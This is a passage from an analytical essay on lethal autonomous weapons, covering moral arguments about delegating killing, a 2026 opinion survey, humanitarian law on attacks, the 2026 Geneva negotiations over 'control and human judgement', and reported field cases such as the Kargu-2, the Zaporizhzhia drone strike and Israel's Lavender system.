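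1. People violate someone's right not to be killed only if they breach a duty not to kill him.
2. Machines have no duties.
3. So if a machine kills an innocent person and no human has breached a duty, nobody has violated his right.

The victim would then be merely unlucky, like someone killed by lightning or a shark. Eggert finds this unsatisfying, because an innocent victim seems to have been wronged and to have a claim to compensation. To avoid this conclusion, one could reject the first step, as Judith Jarvis Thomson did, and allow that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. But then a falling boulder could violate rights. One could also build machines that behave as though they had duties, but Eggert objects that they still wouldn't understand or care about those duties.

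The puzzle is less serious if the crew are the ones who kill. They do not choose which truck the munition hits, but their duties continue after the launch, and they can breach those duties by launching carelessly. The puzzle remains for deaths that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, some of which may be bad luck.

Eggert has a related worry that handing a wrong act to a machine could make it permissible. Most people think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. If this is wrong partly because of the attitude of someone who uses another person that way, it might seem permissible to let a robot push him, since a robot has no such attitude. Eggert suggests avoiding this result by basing the rules on victims' rights, for example with a rule never to kill civilians. That seems right, because the man has the same complaint whether a person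 or a robot pushes him, and he can also complain about whoever put the robot there.

Her own objection to delegation rests on what she calls moral receptiveness, the ability to recognise and weigh moral considerations and to care about getting the answer right. She thinks we owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents who have this ability, which is also why we wouldn't appoint a psychopath as a judge. On this view, a morally receptive person would have to decide both whether to kill and whom to kill. The crew decided to kill, but they left the choice of whom to kill partly to the munition.

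Eggert treats this as one consideration among others and accepts that reducing harm also matters. In the campaign, it is a reason not to use the autonomous weapons, but the lives of 30 civilians are a reason to use them. She gives no formula for weighing the two.

### The chance of mercy

Alex Leveringhaus starts from the fact that a person can decide not to shoot. A soldier with an enemy in his sights may lower his rifle out of pity, even though the law would let him fire. The munition's crew can decide not to launch it, but if they can't recall it after launch, nobody can spare the driver out of pity when it finds him.

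Heyns recounts a famous case from December 1943, when the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a badly damaged American B-17 bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, a high military decoration. Instead he escorted it to safety. Heyns says that an attack in war normally has to be lawful and also warranted in a person's judgment. Autonomous weapons remove the second requirement.

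In the invented campaign, the soldiers let 100 fighters go out of mercy. The example assumes that this makes no military difference, but some of those fighters might kill people later. Soldiers who are free to depart from the rules out of pity can also shoot someone out of anger, and some of the 60 civilians may have died that way.

Engineers could also program a weapon to spare certain people, such as anyone who is asleep or running away. If the weapons spared the same 100 fighters, they would kill 930 people, compared with 1,000 deaths if soldiers fought. Leveringhaus could reply that this isn't mercy, because nobody has taken pity on anyone. He would be right that "mercy" is the wrong word, but the fighters would still survive. His argument is more convincing for cases that no designer thought of. An air force in 1943, for example, would probably not have written a rule telling its pilots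 to escort enemy bombers home.

Mercy requires someone to perceive the victim while they can still stop the attack. The officer has most of an hour to cancel his strike, but if he sees only a name, he has little to take pity on. The battery commander can't see into the trench. A munition with a live video link and a working abort button could satisfy Leveringhaus even though it selects its own targets, provided somebody is watching and has time to press the button. Leveringhaus would then have no reason to prefer soldiers to such a weapon.

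### Respect and public opinion

Sparrow's 2016 argument starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war people must treat their enemies as persons. Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to someone must be aimed at him as a subject. If a robot does the killing, this relation between persons seems to be missing.

Sparrow then raises a difficulty for his own side, which is that we could equally treat the robot as a tool. The relation would then hold between the victim and the officer who launches the robot. She doesn't know whom she will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away. If that officer can respect the people in the building, the munition's crew can respect the driver. Nagel's principle alone therefore doesn't require more nearness than long-range weapons already allow.

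So Sparrow looks at what using such a tool expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the enemy no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows contempt for the value of his life. If they do, using autonomous weapons is disrespectful even when the weapons kill fewer civilians, and he considers this enough to justify a treaty against them. Convention would also determine how close a human must be to the decision to kill. He admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than many critics would like.

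Opinion polls are relevant to Sparrow's argument because it has a premise about what people think, though polls can't usually establish whether something is wrong. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos recruited them from online panels between late January and early March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from studying satellite pictures to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

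The autonomous defence system had the lowest average rating in all nine countries. The table gives results from four of them, along with the average agreement, also on a scale from 1 to 7, with a general statement about machines.

| | Germany | France | Italy | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 5.04 | 4.67 |
| AI suggests attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 4.45 |
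| AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.65 | 3.89 |
| Agreement that no machine should decide who lives or dies unless a human controls it | 6.17 | 6.12 | 6.14 | 6.13 |

Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but it is 4. Britain was the only one of the nine countries where the average for the autonomous system was below 4.

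The last two rows are hard to reconcile. People agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, yet they gave middling ratings to a machine that apparently makes such decisions on its own. Perhaps they endorse a moral principle more readily than they apply it. The question also described a defensive system that destroys "enemy units", which may have made them think of vehicles and missiles. Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral opposition would have mattered more if they had asked about an offensive weapon.

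They also found that moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with support for the six uses taken as a whole. It was associated with lower support for the autonomous system, with a coefficient of −0.17, in an analysis they had not planned. The belief that AI benefits society had a much stronger association with support for the same system, at 0.74. These are correlations from a single survey, so they don't show what caused anyone's opinion.

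The survey partly supports Sparrow, since unease about autonomous killing is clearly widespread. But average ratings near the middle of the scale fall well short of revulsion, and a person might call a weapon inappropriate because they expect it to malfunction, without thinking that it insults anyone. Opinions also differed between countries. The gap between ratings of lethal and non-lethal uses was largest in Europe and smaller in China and Taiwan. If respect depends on shared understandings, it is unclear whose understanding should count when two countries at war don't share one.

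## What the law requires of the people behind an attack

The same treaties usually bind two countries at war, even if they disagree about what respect requires. The most important one here is Additional Protocol I, which governments added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States, Israel and Turkey have not. The ICRC still considers most of the protocol's rules on attacks binding on every state as customary law.

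The protocol gives people duties for each "attack", so how close the law requires them to be to a death depends largely on what counts as one attack. It doesn't mention autonomous weapons or specify how close anyone has to be.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at enemy fighters, civilians who are taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A school can be a military objective while soldiers are sleeping there and stop being one when they leave. Attackers must also spare soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have left them helpless. If they doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must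 assume that he is.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians nearby is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The protocol sets no ratio between the two. The test is what attackers could expect beforehand, so an attack may be lawful even if it does far more harm than anyone had reason to expect.

Article 57, on precautions, specifies who has to do the checking. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must:

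- do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives
- choose weapons and methods that avoid harm to civilians, or at least minimise it
- refrain from launching the attack if they expect disproportionate harm

The people behind an attack don't have to be near the victim. A general who plans an air raid has the same duties as a pilot who decides to drop a bomb, and each must do what is feasible from where they are. An officer who approved a strike on a house after 30 seconds probably didn't do everything feasible if he had an hour to spare and a colleague had fresh video of the house. But if the man he was targeting was about to fire a rocket, the officer may have had only 30 seconds to decide.

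The protocol places these duties on people, so the crew can't hand them over to the loitering munition. The crew can still use machines to carry them out, as gunners already use radar to identify aircraft. The dispute is about whether the crew has verified a target if they have only given the munition a target profile and have good reasons to trust it.

### The duty to cancel

Article 57 also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The article doesn't specify to whom this must become apparent. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty applies only to people who have the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack.

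The munition's crew have no practical way to stop the attack, because they have no video link and no abort button. If the truck pulls up outside a wedding at 10:30, the guests can see that an attack would be a disaster, but the crew don't know about the wedding and couldn't stop the attack if they did.

The crew might therefore say that they never breached the duty to cancel. A prosecutor could reply that the crew should have used a munition with a video link, since Article 57 also covers the choice of weapons. That reply is strong if they had such a munition available and the enemy wasn't jamming radio signals. Otherwise, their compliance depends on whether what they knew at 10:00 was good enough to justify launching.

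### How much counts as one attack

The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". It sets no limit on how long an attack can last or how much ground it can cover. Twelve aircraft bombing one airfield are plainly making one attack, and a whole war plainly isn't one, but the definition doesn't settle the cases in between.

Suppose the munition has enough fuel to search its 20 square kilometres for an hour. If the launch, the search and the strike are all one attack, the crew can carry out their duties at 10:00 by judging whether the target profile, the area and their information about it are good enough for the next hour. The last human judgement may then come an hour before the death, or a week before if the munition carries enough fuel.

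If the attack is only the dive at 10:40, the crew still planned it, so they must verify that this truck is a military objective, even though they have never seen it. Unless the munition's match counts as their verification, they have not done what the law requires.

Lawyers faced a similar problem with mines. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol reports a general feeling that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers someone. On that view, if an engineer buries a mine in a path and somebody walks down the path a year later, the attack occurs on the day of the walk. But nobody concluded that the engineer had to come back and check each person who approached.

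The size of an attack also affects proportionality. Suppose the crew launch ten munitions. Nine find trucks on empty roads, where each strike is expected to kill 0.1 civilians. The tenth finds its truck beside a school, where the strike is expected to kill six. If the ten strikes are one attack, the total is 6.9 expected civilian deaths for ten trucks, or 0.69 per truck, and a commander might call that proportionate. If they are ten attacks, the last one is expected to kill six civilians for a single truck, which is much harder to defend. Before the launch, the crew could only have estimated the average. Treating the ten strikes as one attack means that nobody has to consider whether destroying the truck beside the school justifies six expected civilian deaths.

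The protocol also forbids bombardments that treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one, which suggests that a single attack can't be indefinitely large. This rule doesn't fit loitering munitions exactly, because it is aimed at armies that flatten everything between the objectives, while a loitering munition hits only what matches its target profile. Britain and several of its allies, however, declared that attackers may assess the military advantage from an attack "considered as a whole". This favours treating larger operations as a single attack, but they didn't say how large the whole could be.

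The organisation Article 36 has argued that a machine shouldn't proceed from one attack to the next without a new human legal judgement. The principle is sensible, but an army could comply with it by calling a week's search one attack. If the principle exists because the crew's information goes out of date, an hour's search might reasonably count as one attack over empty desert and several over a market town, but the protocol contains no such rule.

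### Force outside armed conflict

In armed conflict, a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter who is asleep. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows the police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary, as a last resort, and in proportion to the threat, so an officer may not shoot a sleeping murderer. The ICRC thinks that using autonomous weapons against people in law enforcement would probably not meet these requirements.

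A target profile might pick out a man with a rifle, but before using lethal force the police would also have to know that he is about to kill someone and that they can't stop him by shouting or arresting him. Because this judgement is about one man at one moment, the people who use the force have to make it close to the time they use it and know a good deal about what he is doing. Human Rights Watch doubts that autonomous weapons could assess when force is appropriate and how much to use. It adds that fear of such weapons could keep people away from protests.

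Human rights law also covers the people who plan an operation. In 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army who they honestly believed could set off a car bomb. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights did not fault the soldiers for acting on that belief. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life. The authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar when they could have stopped them, and had not allowed enough for the chance that their intelligence was wrong. So a state can fail in its duties even if the last person to decide did nothing unreasonable.

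These rules still apply in war. The UN General Assembly's draft resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons alongside international humanitarian law. During fighting, however, lawyers usually use humanitarian law to decide whether a killing was arbitrary. The stricter rule therefore matters most to police forces, border guards and armies keeping order away from the front.

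### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American government says that the law of war already requires human judgement, and it opposes any rule that fixes how much. Its policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Human Responsibility Retained*, a Lieber Institute commentary from May 2026, still treats the directive's 2023 version as the basis of American policy.

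The Congressional Research Service explains such judgement as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon will be used, which does not require manual control. The munition's crew made such decisions before launch.

The directive is more specific about time than its best-known phrase suggests. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operators. If it can't, it must stop or request more input. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before anyone develops or fields them. But the commander sets the time limit, so the directive doesn't rule out a limit of a week.

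According to the Lieber Institute commentary, the American standard means in practice that people must be able to intervene and override the weapon when necessary. The directive doesn't seem to go that far, since its definition of an autonomous weapon is not limited to weapons that operators can override. In the commentary's main example, an American destroyer in the Red Sea launches a loitering munition towards a suspected hostile vessel, and the operator has to exercise judgement before authorising the strike. That example has a person in the loop, so it doesn't help to decide how much judgement is appropriate when nobody will authorise the individual strike.

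At the Geneva talks in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. That wording describes how people should make a decision but doesn't specify when they must make it. A crew could decide carefully and in good faith at 10:00 without knowing about the wedding at 10:30.

### Limits on targets

The ICRC thinks existing law needs additions. In its December 2025 position paper, it said it could hardly imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. A weapon would have to recognise both that someone was a soldier and whether he was wounded or trying to surrender. This is the ICRC's main legal reason for proposing a ban on weapons that a person's presence can trigger.

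In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC also asked governments to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. It gave the example of a civilian bus that an army uses temporarily to carry troops. The bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change use.

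This proposal addresses the gap between judgement and death by restricting the weapon to targets about which an early judgement is likely to stay true, rather than by requiring a person to make a later one. The ICRC's ban would clearly prohibit the anti-personnel mine. The crew's munition is a borderline case, because an armed pick-up could be considered military by nature, since it has a gun bolted to it, or only by use, since it is otherwise an ordinary truck. The farmer who has just bought one and hasn't yet removed the gun is a good reason for the second, stricter reading.

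Limiting a weapon's targets doesn't settle how long it may search for them. A crew that sends a munition to search for tanks for a week knows roughly what it will strike, but not when or where, and a tank might be parked next to a hospital when the munition finds it.

### Chinese and European positions

China has said that it supports a binding treaty, but only when conditions are "ripe". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), it proposed in 2022 to ban weapons that have all of these features:

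- The weapon is lethal.
- It is fully autonomous, and nobody can intervene.
- Nobody can terminate its operation.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
- It evolves in ways that people don't control.

A weapon that lacks any one of these features escapes the ban, so an engineer could make an otherwise prohibited weapon permissible by adding an off switch. The crew's munition has the first three features, but it isn't indiscriminate if it works properly, and it doesn't evolve. For all weapons outside the ban, China asks for "appropriate" human involvement. According to the Lieber Institute commentary, this is closer to supervision by a person on the loop than to approval of every target, even though Chinese delegates often say that weapons must always remain under human control.

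Europe has no single position. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe wants human control at every stage of a weapon's life, including programming. But it accepts that states could choose among "significant control, effective control or appropriate levels of human judgement", the last of which is essentially the American standard. Austria told a UN meeting in September 2026 that humans must always remain in control, and called for treaty negotiations. At the same meeting, Britain wanted the work to continue in Geneva on a mandate that could attract broad support, and did not ask for a binding treaty, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

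### "Control and human judgement"

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter that follows the Geneva talks, describes a question that the chair, Robert in den Bosch, put to governments. He asked whether humanitarian law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon makes its selection.

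The December 2025 draft circulated by the CCW GGE on LAWS called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Someone who wants a person watching every strike can accept this phrase, and so can someone who thinks a good decision before launch is enough.

The version that governments adopted in September 2026, which UNODA lists as the group's final report, reverses that order. OhmyNews, a South Korean outlet whose writer attended the talks, reports that "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment". The United States led the push for this change, and Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported it. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China preferred to keep "human judgment" first.

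Egypt objected that control is meaningful only if somebody has first made a judgement. It argued that if control comes first in the text, a state might claim to comply simply by fitting a safety device to the machine.

The new word order also affects which nouns "human" describes. It can describe both nouns in "human judgement and control", but in "control and human judgement" only the judgement is clearly human. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates to attach "human" to both words for this or a very similar reason. The reversal suited the United States, which had refused the phrase "human control" six months earlier. But Greece, which also preferred the old wording, said it could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. So the change probably matters less if the rest of the paragraph is read as Greece read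 it.

Ireland and Norway secured an additional sentence after pressing for it for several days. Under that sentence, as OhmyNews quotes it, "human beings need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary to ensure compliance" with humanitarian law, however they exercise control, and they must also put those measures into practice. This largely meets Egypt's objection, because fitting a safety device doesn't satisfy the requirement unless a person has judged what the situation requires.

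The sentence still doesn't require a judgement about each strike. The munition's crew might decide that ten minutes over one stretch of road is safe enough, set the munition accordingly and launch it, and they would then have determined and implemented the measures. OhmyNews takes the sentence to mean that commanders must take steps such as narrowing the area and time, or making sure that a drone can stop when civilians appear. That reasonably describes what good commanders would do, but the quoted words let them judge which of these measures are necessary.

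### What governments took out

The text lost several provisions during the last week of the talks. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed some of the changes "at last minute". Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the governments that weakened the text.

One clause deleted from the December draft told states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that can't be used lawfully, though it let them keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. According to OhmyNews, the chair removed it because governments couldn't agree whether it should be an obligation or a recommendation. Germany, Austria, Ireland, Chile, New Zealand, Belgium and Brazil formally expressed regret over the deletion. Using these weapons is still illegal even without the clause.

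Governments also cut the references to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC had called these essential in its August comments on the July draft. At least one delegation defended reliability, predictability and traceability, according to a United Nations transcript. Australia had suggested, as a compromise, requiring only that weapons be "adequately" predictable and explainable, so that people could make an informed judgement. Australia also complained that some of the terms have separate technical meanings, according to another United Nations transcript.

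The crew's duties under Additional Protocol I don't depend on the Geneva text, so OhmyNews overstates the effect of the deletion when it argues that nobody can be held responsible if investigators can't trace what a weapon did. But without a record of what the munition detected, it would be much harder to prove that the crew had breached those duties. Part of the requirement also survived. When the chair presented the report a week later, he said its measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. In the United Nations transcript, he doesn't explain how well they must understand them.

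Human Rights Watch lists further deletions, including references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons. It says the text once covered all international law and now covers only humanitarian law. The chair described the scope a little more broadly, as compliance with international law "applicable in armed conflict". In either case, a police force that wanted to use an autonomous weapon would find little in the report about its duties.

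### Turkey's recorded understanding

On the evening of 4 September, shortly before the report was adopted, Turkey said it could join the consensus only on certain understandings. The main one was that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law or require constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair agreed to put the statement on record.

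Turkey also said that the word "must", which appears in several paragraphs, only reflects obligations that each state already has. Turkey hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, and it added that by accepting these paragraphs it was not admitting that customary law binds it to the Protocol's rules. On this view, a paragraph about legal reviews, for example, requires nothing of Turkey that it hadn't already accepted elsewhere.

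This is one government's interpretation, and it doesn't bind the others. But it is hard to prove wrong, because the report isn't legally binding and governments wrote it without deciding what kind of instrument it was for. Russia took a similar position a few days later, calling human control important for complying with humanitarian law but wanting each state to choose its own "specific forms and methods" of control. Under that approach, a crew's government could approve a search lasting an hour or a week and say that it had exercised control in its own way.

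### The November mandate

The review conference that received the report ended early on 21 November 2026. It decided by consensus, so any member could block a proposal. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that a majority supported a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed it. Some delegations objected to giving the experts a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference gave them a mandate to "develop" one instead.

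The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) reports that they could still recommend a binding protocol, which would join the convention's existing protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding treaty was still open. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee resolution the month before. In November 2025, 156 states supported a similar resolution, while the United States and Russia opposed it and China abstained.

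The conference president expected it to become clear over the next two years which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which it only regulates. Austria had warned in September that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate wouldn't resolve the outstanding issues.

### The same launch under each standard

Suppose a crew wants to send a munition with no video link to hunt tanks over a province for a week, and nobody can recall it after launch. The crew has tested it thoroughly, and their commander has approved the search. The table shows which part of each standard would determine whether they may launch it.

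| Standard | What the answer depends on | Does it set a maximum time? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | What is "feasible", and what counts as one attack | No |
| American directive | What level of judgement is "appropriate", and what the commander intended | No, the commander does |
| China's 2022 proposal | Whether all five features are present; if not, what is "appropriate" | No |
| ICRC's two proposed additions | Whether the target is a person, and whether it is military by nature | No |
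| Geneva text of September 2026 | Which measures people judge "necessary" | No |

The tanks pass both of the ICRC's tests, and the munition falls outside China's ban because it isn't indiscriminate and doesn't evolve. Under the other three standards, one could argue for or against the launch. Most military lawyers would surely be uneasy about a week, but because the standards don't give a number, they would have to base their objection on facts about the province, such as how many civilians live there and how often the tanks move.

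### The case for leaving it open

Any single number might be badly wrong for some weapons. A ship's gun may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and requiring a person to approve each shot could get the ship sunk without protecting any civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) support much stricter human control than the United States does, but they too warn against a uniform rule for all weapons.

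The American government also argues that fixed standards would put its forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them. This argument is weaker, because it could be made against almost any law of war. The government's better argument is that emphasising technical control could distract from the people who are accountable. For example, a crew might have a working abort button and still be reckless about where they send the munition.

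Flexible terms are normal in this area of law. "Feasible" and "excessive" have no numerical definition, but commanders apply them, lawyers argue about them and courts sometimes convict people for disregarding them. An exact rule can be easier to evade. If a treaty let a munition search for targets for up to 60 minutes, an army could launch a new one every hour without updating its information and still comply.

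"Feasible" works partly because a court can ask what a particular commander knew and could have done at the time. "Appropriate" is harder to apply if a government can define it for each weapon, keep the definition secret and then review its own compliance. A flexible standard is therefore much easier to defend when it varies with the circumstances and somebody else can check how the commander applied it than when each government also decides whether it has met the standard.

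One compromise is to set stricter requirements for more dangerous uses. The Lieber Institute commentary on American policy recommends minimum procedures for reviewing strikes, systems that are easier to explain, and tiers of control for high-risk functions. States could also require a commander to record, before each launch, where the weapon may search, for how long, and why the information will stay reliable until the search ends. The entries for a ship's gun and a munition over a town would be very different. If the munition then hit a truck outside a wedding, investigators could compare the commander's record with what was known about the town that morning.

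## What is known from combat and experiments about human approval

Investigators can compare a commander's record with a strike only if they know how the weapon came to hit what it hit. Outsiders seldom know this in war, so it is hard to say whether weapons that use software to recognise their targets have already killed someone whom no person selected. Mines clearly have, and armies have used them since the nineteenth century.

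### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In late March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a general who had been besieging Tripoli. A year later, a UN Panel of Experts reported that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. According to the panel, these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. Rešlová reprints the relevant paragraphs of the report in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

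Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) took the panel to imply that soldiers had probably died. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the panel did not say so for certain.

The cautious reading fits the text better. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted drone attacked any given convoy. The remark about programming describes what the weapons could do without a connection, but doesn't establish whether they lacked one that day. In the full paragraph, the sentence mentioning "significant casualties" directly follows a reference to Haftar's Pantsir anti-aircraft systems and continues "even when used in a passive electro-optical role". That phrase describes a missile launcher rather than a soldier, though James Vincent of *The Verge* took the casualties to be among Haftar's forces. Launchers have crews,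 so people may well have died in them, but the panel doesn't say which weapon killed them.

Experts whom Vincent interviewed also disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the panel "heavily implies" that the weapons had used machine learning to find their targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that a Kargu-2 can be used that way, but we don't necessarily know whether it was. He added that long-range missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, which makes it even harder to attribute a death to one weapon.

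### A Ukrainian test in 2024

A more definite but much less documented claim comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company. In June 2026 he described a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and struck without human input. The developers called this "Terminator mode". Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field such weapons.

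The drones had no link, so nobody watched them kill anyone. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* reports that people flew piloted drones over the area afterwards, saw "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. That is a reasonable guess, but Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, and artillery and ordinary drones were also killing people there. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* also mentions Ukrainian quadcopters killing Russian soldiers autonomously in 2024, in a sentence about what Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the *New York Times*. If the claim is his, it is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's claim, but he may have been talking about the same test.

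If the account is true, this is the closest known match to the loitering munition in the invented case. People chose an area, and the drones were to attack any target they found there.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya, a small Russian aircraft, exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The *New York Times* published an investigation in August, based on interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators.

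Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the reasons for thinking that no pilot was flying the drone that struck the city. The drone came in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so specialists could look at the terrain pictures it used for navigation and code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

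Radio silence and a missing antenna are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio. They don't show that it chose a target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would also be silent. The important evidence is the code, which comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, but according to Meduza, the wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the article.

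The specialists think Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, where it would pick its own final target, probably propane tanks. Tom's Hardware reports that it instead failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

Neither a human nor the drone had selected the three people who died. The drone's software had selected at most a propane tank. The drone killed them only in the thin sense, and under Davidson's test the operators killed them by launching it.

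It is also unclear how much the operators left to the software. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says they directed the drone towards a specific petrol station. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* says they sent it to an area "without designating a target". The two descriptions are compatible. If the station counts as the target, the software only chose which part of it to hit, and Russia could argue that people had determined the "specific target" in the Geneva report's sense. If each tank counts as a separate target, the software chose which one to hit.

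Ukrainians who know the technology describe it very differently. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said, "Machines are making decisions to strike." Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the same drone a pre-programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track particular objects, according to Interia's *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie*. They seem to agree on how the drone works but disagree on whether to call that deciding.

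Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Reuters, presumably not counting mines, reported in the same month that there was no known use of fully autonomous weapons against people. Both statements can be true, because a drone that targets propane tanks has not been used "against people", even if it kills some. The 2024 test would be a use against people, but whether it is "known" depends on how much evidence is required.

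### Why outsiders usually can't tell

Kallenborn said that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Video from the ground shows a quadcopter diving in either case. The difference is in the software settings, and the explosion normally destroys the computer that held them.

*Small Wars Journal* notes that a drone with no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it harder to establish what happened and easier for an army to deny it. Both armies also have reasons to distort the truth, and a manufacturer may want to advertise a capability that its government wants to deny. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were unusually lucky because several drones failed to explode and the computers were unencrypted.

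Ordinary practice at the front is close enough to autonomy to add to the confusion. A pilot picks a target on a screen, and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone, used by dozens of units, whose computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Its maker, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says that the human decides how to use the tool, and that such software can also let a drone choose a target autonomously.

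Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human makes the decision to use the technology. But deciding to use the guidance is not quite the same as deciding which vehicle to hit. In tests that month, according to the *Hindustan Times*, each drone had to detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on to it and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. If only one vehicle is in view, the pilot has chosen it by pointing the drone in that direction, but if there are three, it matters a good deal whether the pilot or the drone picks the target.

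### Lavender and the 20-second approval

In much of the killing that people attribute to AI, a person approves what software proposes, so the question is whether that person makes the decision. The best-known accounts of this come from Israel's war in Gaza.

In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in which six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants in Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. Early in the war, officers checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved its general use for choosing human targets. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man,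 and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

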